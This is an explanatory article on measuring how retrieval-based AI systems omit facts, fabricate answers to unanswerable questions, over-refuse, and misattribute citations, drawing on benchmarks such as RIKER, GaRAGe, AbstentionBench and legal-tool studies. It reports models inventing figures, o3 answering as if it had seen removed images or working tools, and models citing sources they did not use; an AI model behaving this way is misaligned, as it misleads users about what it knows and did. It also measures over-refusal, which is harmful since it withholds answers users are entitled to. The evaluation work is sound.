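Jacovi and colleagues published the scores with and without the first step. The table gives the five leading models, with their ranks in brackets.

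| Model | Support only | After disqualification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 (1) | 82.9 (2) | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 (2) | 83.6 (1) | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 (3) | 80.0 (3) | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 (4) | 79.4 (4) | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 (5) | 78.8 (5) | −1.0 |

The rule had little effect on this ranking. The two leaders swapped places, but they were 0.2 points apart before the rule and 0.7 after, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. The other four models lost between 0.4 and 1.2 points and kept their places.

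Many of the models' answers may still have been incomplete, because an answer is ineligible only if all three judges reject it. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers. "Up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April" would almost certainly pass the first step because it addresses the employee's request, and it would pass the second because the handbook supports it. The rule stops a model from gaining points with empty answers, but it doesn't measure how much a reasonable-looking answer leaves out.

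Cheng and colleagues kept the two steps in the current version of FACTS Grounding. Publishing each model's share of ineligible answers would help explain low scores such as o3's.

### Scoring against a list of required facts

Measuring partial omissions requires a list of what a good answer contains. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US standards institute NIST, used such lists in 2024 to evaluate systems with retrieval. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes the method, which dates from 2003 or earlier. An assessor lists "information nuggets", facts that can be judged present in an answer with a yes or a no, and marks as vital those that a good answer must contain. The last step is to record which nuggets each answer supports. In the 2024 test, a person or model did this and could also choose "partial support".

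For the employee's question, the list might have four nuggets: the total of 1,080 francs, the deadline, the approval rule and the nightly rate. The first three are vital. The answer "Up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April" contains two of the three vital nuggets (67%) and two of all four (50%). If the assessor had marked the approval rule as merely useful, the same answer would score 100% on vital nuggets. So the assessor makes most of the judgements while writing the list, before anyone scores an answer.

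This takes a lot of work. For the main task, 20 groups submitted 93 sets of answers, but NIST had the staff to assess only 31 of them, according to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025). The organisers therefore tested a language model on the same steps. It produced about 18 nuggets per topic, compared with about 14 when people wrote or edited the list. People also marked fewer nuggets as vital than the model did, and used "partial support" much less often when they checked the answers. A score from a machine-written list is therefore not directly comparable with one from a human list, even for the same answer.

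In medicine, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) has clinicians choose a small set of key facts for each patient. An evaluator then checks whether the summary includes each fact, rather than rating its overall quality. A short fixed list also avoids the inconsistency of having models break text into facts. In earlier work that the paper cites, one model produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another. The MedAgentBrief system wrote the drafts in the Stanford pilot, and the fact lists are meant for checking it continually while doctors use it.

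Like recall, a score based on a list of required facts does not penalise what an answer adds. An answer that gives all three vital facts and then invents a breakfast allowance scores 100%, and so does an answer that copies out the whole handbook. The TREC organisers separately assessed whether cited sources supported the answers. Evaluators should likewise publish a faithfulness score next to the completeness score.

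FACTS Multimodal, the image test on the FACTS Leaderboard, shows why it is useful to measure both coverage and contradictions. For each question, people wrote a list of essential and non-essential facts. An answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on contradictions if it contains none. Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage for 68.4% of questions and on contradictions for 57.3%, while GPT-5 passed on coverage for 59.9% and on contradictions for 64.7%. Their overall scores, which require an answer to pass both, were only two points apart, at 46.1% and 44.1%. Someone who worries most about missing conditions might choose Gemini, and someone who worries most about false statements might choose GPT-5, but neither could see the reason for their choice in the overall scores.

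### Invented details and unread notes in a hospital system

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a study of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. The researchers measured what the tool invented and how much of the record it used in 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters.

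An automatic detector built for the study split each summary into small factual units and checked each one for invented content. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary. The "twelve percent of time" in the headline is therefore misleading, because the figure is a share of units. The share of summaries with at least one flagged unit could be far higher.

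The detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of units in a validation set, but the set had only 295 units from five summaries. If every disagreement was a false alarm and the same held across the other summaries, the true rate would be closer to 9%. If the detector also missed inventions, the true rate could be higher than the published one.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, which Yesil Science describes as ignoring more than 94% of the record. The share of important facts it missed may be different. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a few recent ones may cover much of what a doctor needs, but they may also leave out an allergy recorded years ago. The low figure suggests that the tool could be missing facts, but measuring how much it missed would require a list of required facts for each patient.

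The tool may also leave out different facts from one run to the next. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. A tool could therefore pass a completeness check on one summary and omit a vital fact from the next, so an evaluator should generate several summaries for each patient.

*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* asked clinicians directly about omissions. A breast surgery team used an AI assistant to summarize 62 patients' charts in September 2025. The team gave 84% of the summaries a high score for accuracy, but 45% a negative score for leaving out relevant information. These are ratings on a five-point scale and don't show how many facts were missing. Even so, a hospital that asked only about accuracy would have had little reason to look for omissions.

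## Questions the documents do not answer

Extraction accuracy and completeness apply only to questions that the documents answer. Suppose a company tests two assistants on 100 such questions, and both find the right answer to 95. On the other five, the first assistant replies that it can't find the answer, while the second guesses and gets one right, so it scores 96 to the first's 95. The company chooses the second assistant because of its higher score. When an employee then asks for the nightly limit in Zurich, which the documents don't give, the assistant makes one up.

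If the documents answer every question in a test, a system never needs to decline, and guessing can only raise its score. To measure how often a system makes up an answer when it should decline, an evaluator has to include questions that the documents do not answer.

### Five kinds of unanswerable question

The documents may not answer a question for several reasons, and what makes a good reply depends on the reason. In the table, an entity is the person, place or thing the question asks about, and a field is one detail about it.

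| What is missing | Question to the travel assistant | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The entity | "What is the nightly limit in Zurich?" | The handbook gives no limit for Zurich |
| A field of an entity that is present | "What is the meal allowance in Geneva?" | The handbook gives a nightly limit for Geneva but no meal allowance |
| A fact that the question assumes (a false premise) | "Which form do I need for the business-class flights the handbook allows?" | The handbook does not mention flights |
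| Part of the evidence | "How much can I claim for three nights in Geneva and two in Zurich?" | Up to 540 francs for Geneva, but the handbook gives no limit for Zurich |
| The whole file, because the upload failed | "What is the nightly limit in Geneva?" | No handbook has arrived |

Questions about an entity the documents never mention make the clearest test. If the handbook doesn't cover Zurich, a specific limit for Zurich can't have come from it. A question about a missing detail of an entity the documents do mention is probably more likely to draw an invented answer, because the context contains related material, such as a passage about Geneva with a figure in francs. The answer can also be harder to score. If a lease has no clause about pets, a reader might accept "There is no pet deposit", but the lease only supports "The lease does not mention a pet deposit".

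Declining to answer is not enough when the question has a false premise. The reply "I don't know which form you need" leaves the employee believing that the company pays for business class. When the documents give the limit for Geneva but not for Zurich, declining the whole question leaves out the Geneva limit, while an answer of 900 francs wrongly applies that limit to Zurich.

The answer "The handbook gives no limit for Geneva" is a false claim if the model never received the handbook. A similar mistake is possible when the retriever misses the passage with the answer. The evaluator therefore has to record whether a question is unanswerable from the whole collection or only from the retrieved passages. A reply such as "The passages I found do not give a limit" is accurate in both cases.

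### Fabrication, abstention and over-refusal

Three rates describe how a system handles a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions:

fabrication rate = f / u

abstention rate = a / u

over-refusal rate = r / n

Here u is the number of unanswerable questions, f is the number of these that get a specific answer from the system, and a is the number it declines. There are n answerable questions, of which the system declines r. If every reply is either a specific answer or a refusal, the first two rates add up to 100%. Some replies are both, such as "The handbook gives no limit for Zurich, but 160 francs should be fine." An evaluator should count that as a fabrication, because the employee will probably act on the number.

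A system can lower its fabrication rate by declining more often, but it will then usually decline more questions that it could have answered. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen as an assistant becomes more cautious:

| When the assistant declines | Extraction accuracy | Over-refusal rate | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| When it is unsure | 90% | 8% | 20% |
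| Unless it is certain | 70% | 30% | 3% |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The assistant in the last row is useless but has the best fabrication rate, just as a model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The assistant in the first row has the best over-refusal rate. Evaluators therefore need to publish both rates or combine them in a score that deducts points for wrong answers.

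### How RIKER builds its documents and questions

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced a test called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). Most evaluators start with documents and pay people to work out the right answers. RIKER starts with the answers:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties, dates and amounts, and with the relationships between them.
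2. It writes documents from the database using templates. These are leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations, with variations in style, section order and optional clauses. The same people appear across all three types.
3. It generates questions from the database, together with their answers.
4. A scoring program compares each reply with the stored answer. The questions specify a format, such as "Reply with only the number", so no judge has to interpret the reply.

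Because the program invents the people and companies, a model can't know about them from training. A new random seed also produces a fresh collection, so developers can't train their models on the answers. When Roig tested four models on four such collections, overall accuracy varied by 1.5 points for each of the two best models and by 6.1 points for the weakest.

The questions have twelve levels:

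| Level | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find a fact that one document states outright, such as the monthly rent |
| 2 | Make a small inference, such as a lease's length from its dates |
| 3 | Find a fact in an optional section, such as the pet deposit |
| 4 | Combine several conditions within one document |
| 5–10 | Count, add up, compare, list, follow links or reason about dates across documents |
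| 11 | Recognise that a person or company appears in no document |
| 12 | Recognise that a document lacks a field, such as a pet deposit |

RIKER's levels 11 and 12 test for fabrication. The names in level 11 come from the unused part of the pool that supplied the real names, so they look just as plausible. RIKER does not test false premises, partial evidence or missing files, and it reports a single fabrication rate for both levels, so readers can't tell which level leads to more fabrication.

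### Extraction and fabrication in 35 models

In the larger 2026 study, Roig ran RIKER on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The table shows results for contexts of 32,000 tokens, with each model at the temperature that gave it the best overall accuracy.

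| Model | Extraction accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick was one point behind GLM 4.5 at finding facts, but it fabricated answers 15 times as often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were also about equally good at finding facts, but their fabrication rates differed by 47 points. A company that tested only answerable questions would see little reason to choose one model over the other in either pair.

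Extracting facts accurately and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities, as Roig concludes, but they go together more often than Roig's description, "weakly correlated", suggests. Across all 35 models, the rank correlation between high extraction accuracy and low fabrication is about 0.80, partly because the weakest models do badly at both. Among the 21 models with extraction accuracy above 88%, it is about 0.62. Extraction accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to rule out poor models, but it can be badly misleading about how much a particular good model fabricates.

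Model size did not reliably predict fabrication either. At the best temperature for avoiding fabrication, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had rates of 40%, 50% and 27%. Roig suspects that training explains more of the difference than size does, but the study did not vary the training to test this.

How much a fabrication rate matters depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Suppose employees ask Llama 4 Maverick 1,000 questions, of which 50 have no answer in the documents. At the rates in the table, it would fail on about 31 of the answerable questions and fabricate answers to about 14 of the unanswerable ones. If 200 questions had no answer, it would fail on about 26 answerable questions and fabricate about 57 answers. Fabrications outnumber failures on answerable questions once more than about one question in ten is unanswerable.

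The mixture of questions also affects Roig's "faithfulness" score, which combines levels 1 to 4 with levels 11 and 12. Roig's "grounding" score is extraction accuracy on levels 1 to 4. Neither score involves checking each claim in an answer against the documents. The 2026 results weight the two groups of questions equally, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 68.5% for "faithfulness". With the 2025 study's mixture of about five extraction questions for each probe, the same performance would have scored about 83%.

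Small sets of probes can also give misleading results. The 2025 test at 32,000 tokens had 110 questions, about 11 of them probes. Qwen3 Next 80B had a fabrication rate of 40.9% in that test, compared with 7.0% in the larger study. Roig attributed the high figure to the small number of questions. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a set of 126 probes, which is enough to separate 2% from 29% but not to rank models that are a point or two apart. GLM 4.5's rate ranged from 1.2% to 1.9%, depending on the temperature and hardware.

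### Longer contexts

Most models fabricated more as the context grew. The table gives each model's rate at the temperature and on the hardware that suited it best:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1% | 3% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 39% | 43% |
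| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 32% | – |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated answers more often at 128,000. GLM 4.6 was among the best models at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it invented answers to most of the probes, even though it officially supports contexts that long. A company should therefore test a model at the context length it plans to use.

Roig also reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only 11 models could accept contexts that long, and the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them.

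Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less at 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%. It may have declined more questions of every kind. RIKER's results don't show whether it did, because the benchmark counts a refusal on an answerable question as an ordinary extraction error and has no separate over-refusal rate. Extraction accuracy does set an upper limit on over-refusal. For example, GLM 4.5 answered 97.7% of the extraction questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, so it can't have declined more than 2.3% of them.

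Accuracy fell more with context length on questions that span several documents than on simple extraction. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on multi-document questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, where its extraction accuracy was still 82%.

Temperature had less effect on fabrication. Raising it above zero reduced fabrication in about half (48 of 90) of the combinations of model, context length and hardware that Roig compared, although many developers set it to zero to get more factual answers. In long contexts, models also got stuck repeating themselves more often at zero. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of its replies at 128,000 tokens with the temperature at zero, and in 2% with it at one.

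Results were almost the same on hardware from different makers, except for DeepSeek V3.1, which fabricated 14% of the time on AMD chips but only 6% to 8% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that the version of the software running the model caused the difference. If so, a different version could roughly double the fabrication rate even with the same model, documents and questions.

RIKER's results may not carry over to a company's own files. Documents generated from templates are tidier than real ones, which contradict each other, use several names for the same thing and have exceptions in footnotes. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. RIKER's documents are all in English, and the study included no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The experiments date from about Christmas 2025, so they don't cover the models that companies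 have adopted since. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor with an interest in how businesses use AI on their documents. Automatic scoring limits bias in individual verdicts, but no other group has yet repeated the findings with a different test.

### Whether the context is sufficient

RIKER knows which questions have answers because it wrote the documents. For real documents, someone has to decide whether the context contains enough to answer each question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define this as follows, with Q for the question and C for the context:

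(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

The definition needs no reference answer, and A′ does not have to be true, so the travel handbook is sufficient for a question about the Swiss capital. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient.

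Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 difficult examples, and its labels matched the human labels on 93% of them. They then used it to check existing tests. One was MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Joren and colleagues used only the MuSiQue questions that are supposed to be answerable, but 55.4% of them came with insufficient context. An evaluator who trusts the official labels on such a test would mark many justified refusals as over-refusals.

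Adding documents also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this is an improvement, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

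The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory and some from guessing, which works half the time for a yes-or-no question. In other cases the context supplied part of the answer and the rest came from the model's memory. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film but not the television role needed to answer the question, so the role had to come from memory.

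Because of these correct answers, Joren and colleagues decided against simply blocking every answer with insufficient context. They trained a small statistical model to predict errors from two signals, whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model was. The system declines when the predicted risk is too high. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

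selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Lowering the permitted risk raises selective accuracy but reduces coverage. Using both signals instead of confidence alone improved selective accuracy, with maximum gains of 2 to 10 percentage points depending on the model, but it made no difference for one model on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues also tried training models on examples with the answer "I don't know". This could make a Mistral model decline more often, but the model then gave fewer correct answers.

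For a travel assistant, simply blocking answers when the context is insufficient is more attractive. Joren and colleagues wanted to keep correct answers that drew on the model's memory, but a model has no memory of this company's limit for Zurich. Any figure it gives without sufficient context is a guess, however confident the model is.

### Declining when the passages are merely related

When search results don't answer a question, they usually still contain passages on the right subject, but these don't settle the question or are out of date. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) pairs 2,366 questions with passages from the web and from collections such as company emails and financial filings. Professional annotators judged more than 35,000 passages for relevance and found that the right response to 427 of the questions was a refusal.

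The table gives results for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 1.4% |
| Mixtral | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| Nova Micro | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Mistral | 5.2% | 0.8% |

Even the best model answered more than two thirds of the questions it should have declined. Over-refusal was rare, so these models had much room to become more cautious. GPT-4o's advantage over Nova Micro came with more over-refusal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made both errors less often than Mixtral. Better models can therefore reduce both errors, even if changing how cautious a given model is only trades one for the other.

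Sorodoc and colleagues counted whether a model declined to answer, so the remaining 69% of GPT-4o's replies were not necessarily all fabrications. Some might have accurately reported what an outdated passage contained. GPT-4o was also the judge and could have favoured its own replies. All eleven models are now old, so the low rates are a reason for evaluators to test for this problem, but they don't show how well current models handle it.

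A model that declined reliably also did not necessarily give well-supported answers. GPT-4o was the most reliable at declining questions the passages did not answer, but the passages fully supported only 62.9% of the answers it gave, compared with 81.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

An evaluator can separate a failure to decline from a failure to understand by starting with questions that models can already answer. *RefusalBench* took its 100 starting questions from GaRAGe, all of which leading models had already answered with full marks. Each question comes with ten passages, some relevant and some distracting. If an evaluator removes the passage needed to answer one of these questions and the model still gives an answer, the difficulty of the original question can't explain the failure.

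### Missing files and reasoning models

OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test with questions about images, and counted how often models replied as if they had seen them. According to the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model, o3 did this 87% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 9%. In a related test, OpenAI disabled the web browsing tools or made them return errors, and the rate of deceptive replies was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5.

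The improvement may be narrower than these figures suggest, because the tests closely resemble the model's training. OpenAI removed content from requests and broke the model's tools, then rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. On a broader set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 declined 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. So a model that reliably notices a missing file may still invent a limit for Zurich.

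That broader set comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including false premises, questions that nobody can answer, and questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Many of the questions come without documents, so the overall score is only indirect evidence about a travel assistant. The benchmark also defines abstention broadly, including caveats and partial answers. Its automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

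Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. When mathematics problems lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. Sometimes their written reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct final answers during training teaches models to always give an answer. GPT-5's improvement over o3 supports this, since both are reasoning models but OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure.

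Instructions can also help. Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then declined more of the unanswerable questions, without a large rise in unnecessary refusals. A company can easily try this on its own assistant, provided that it also tests answerable questions to catch unnecessary refusals.

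### True answers from memory

Suppose an employee asks the travel assistant which language people speak in Geneva. The handbook doesn't mention it, but the assistant answers "French". This answer is true, but it raises the fabrication rate just as an invented limit for Zurich would.

*BERAG* (2026), on answering questions about images using retrieved documents, includes a similar rule called Strict RAG. If the needed document is missing from the search results, only a refusal is correct. Joren and colleagues instead want a model to answer whenever the context and its own knowledge are enough together.

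The argument for accepting "French" is that it is true and the employee wanted to know. A refusal would send them to a search engine for something the assistant could have told them. Strict RAG can also reward a system for declining every question. If the retriever misses the needed document for 40% of questions, that system scores 40%.

The objection to answering from memory, as with other additions, is that the employee can't tell a remembered fact from one in the handbook. Memory is also unreliable when the documents fall short. In the experiments by Joren and colleagues, 35% to 62% of the replies were correct, and the rest were wrong answers or refusals.

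Adding information from outside the documents is less of a problem if the reply labels it. An employee who reads "The handbook does not say, but people in Geneva speak French" knows that the second half comes from another source and can decide whether to check it. This reply is better than just "French" or a refusal to answer, unless the user needs to know only what the documents contain, as a lawyer reviewing a contract might.

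But a label doesn't make a claim true, and it helps little with facts that only the company could know. The answer "The handbook gives no limit for Zurich, but employers usually allow about 160 francs" makes clear that the figure isn't from the handbook, but an employee might still book a room at that price and find that the company pays less. The model also has to label claims correctly. If it attributes a claim from its training to the handbook, the label gives the employee false confidence.

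Evaluators should score answers separately depending on whether the model labels them as coming from outside the documents. An unlabelled answer from the model's memory is parametric leakage. A labelled fact about the outside world is acceptable if the instructions allow outside knowledge and is an instruction violation otherwise. A specific figure for one of the company's own rules should count as a fabrication, whether or not it is labelled.

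Questions about invented people and companies, like RIKER's, measure fabrication separately from recall because there is no true answer to remember. A second set of questions, about well-known facts that the documents leave out, shows how often the system answers from memory and how often it tells the user that it did.

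## Citations: whether the named source supports the claim and was used

A citation shows readers where to check a claim. An evaluator can ask four questions about the citations in an answer:

- *Existence*: does the cited source exist?
- *Support*: does it support the claim?
- *Coverage*: does every claim that needs a citation have one?
- *Use*: did the model use the source to produce the claim?

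Each answer below fails one question and passes those that come before it in the list.

| Answer to the employee | Problem | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "You must file by 3 April (sentence 7)." | The handbook has only three sentences | Existence |
| "You must file by 3 April (sentence 3)." | Sentence 3 is about approval | Support |
| "You must file by 3 April (sentence 2), and you need a manager's written approval." | The approval rule has no citation | Coverage |
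| "You must file by 3 April (sentence 2)." | The model assumed the usual 30 days, then looked for a sentence that agreed | Use |

A model that had worked out the deadline from sentence 2 would write the same words as the last answer. An evaluator can settle the first three questions by reading the answer and the handbook, but must run an experiment on the model to settle the fourth.

### Citation recall and citation precision

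*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. The system being tested finds 100-word passages in a large collection, writes an answer and cites up to three passages for each sentence. A separate model then checks whether the cited passages support the sentence, much as a person would under Rashkin and colleagues' attribution standard.

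Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the passages P, read together, support sentence s, and 0 if they don't. The two scores are:

citation recall of s = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all passages cited for s, s) = 1; otherwise 0

citation precision of c = 1 if the sentence citing c has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without c. Recall is averaged over sentences and precision over citations. For example, the assistant might write these three sentences:

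| Sentence | Handbook sentences cited | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For six nights in Geneva you can claim up to 1,080 francs, and you need a manager's written approval." | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "You must file within 30 days of your return." | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "If you returned on 4 March, the deadline is 3 April." | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The first sentence needs both of its citations, because neither supports the whole sentence alone. In the second, the citation to the approval rule adds no support. If the assistant deleted the wrong citation from the third sentence, precision would rise to 3/4 but recall would stay the same, so an evaluator needs both scores.

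Recall treats every sentence as needing a citation, so an uncited sentence such as "I'm happy to help" would lower it. Gao and colleagues accept this because nearly all the sentences in their models' answers did need one. Precision can count a citation as irrelevant even when it supports part of a sentence. Suppose the company also has a one-page summary of its travel rules, and the assistant cites both the summary and handbook sentence 1 for the first sentence in the table. Handbook sentence 1 then counts as irrelevant, although it supports the amount.

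A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency as well.

### Citations added after the answer

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer without any documents, then used a retriever to find and cite the best-matching passage for each sentence. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers scored 38.3 for correctness, close to the 40.4 that ChatGPT scored with five passages in its prompt. Citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% with the passages. Even so, about a quarter of the sentences were supported by passages that ChatGPT had not received and so could not have used.

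Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model can also cite a document it didn't rely on when it has the documents and writes its own citations. In what they call post-rationalisation, the model answers from memory, then looks for a document that seems to agree. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one document names Berlin as the capital while another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model answering from memory might cite either. Citing the first would be correct, even though the model didn't rely on it.

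Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it. This differs from the faithfulness of an answer, which doesn't depend on how the model produced the answer.

The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. They assumed that a document shouldn't be cited just because it contains the phrase.

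| Document that received the phrase | Model now cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the rates cover only those cases.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from the answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

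When words were planted in relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on the RAGTruth questions. These rates are lower than 57% partly because they include cases where the model didn't repeat the planted words. The models and the length of the planted phrases also differed.

### What the moved citations can show

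Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

A moved citation is also weak evidence that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the actor's name from the Ledger article and then chosen its citation by matching words. The citation would still be misleading, but the error would be in how the model labels its sources. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

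Neither 57% nor one in seven is an estimate of how often ordinary citations name a source the model didn't use. Ordinary documents don't end with stray phrases from the model's answer, so the test may cause errors that would otherwise be rare. It also misses some citations to unused sources, because a model that answers "Berlin" from memory and cites the right document may keep citing it whatever the researchers add elsewhere.

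Khan and Bhuyan show that the result depends on which citations are counted. They planted words in passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited those passages somewhere 79% to 90% of the time, but without any planted words the figure was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe using this stricter count, so the selection problem doesn't explain their 55%.

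The same study compared Qwen with three search agents that other developers built from it by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably better at resisting the planted words, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points, and the agents could not run their own searches, as they normally do. Still, rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to cite the passage it used.

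Changing the content of the cited passage, as in the earlier example of a handbook with a 17-day deadline, tests use more directly.

### Real cases cited for the wrong rule

Legal research tools show what citation errors look like in professional work. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three tools that retrieve legal documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They graded each answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A correct answer then received one of three further labels, which they illustrate with a question about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

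- *Grounded*: the answer is yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right.
- *Misgrounded*: the answer is yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.
- *Ungrounded*: the answer is yes, with no citation.

An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it is correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. "Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in most research on documents, because the source must also be the right legal authority. An answer that faithfully reports a retrieved case is still misgrounded if the case is from the wrong jurisdiction.

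| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

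LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues note was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both errors.

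Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first, then added citations in a second pass and left out cases marked as no longer good law. If so, the claims that most needed checking had no citation.

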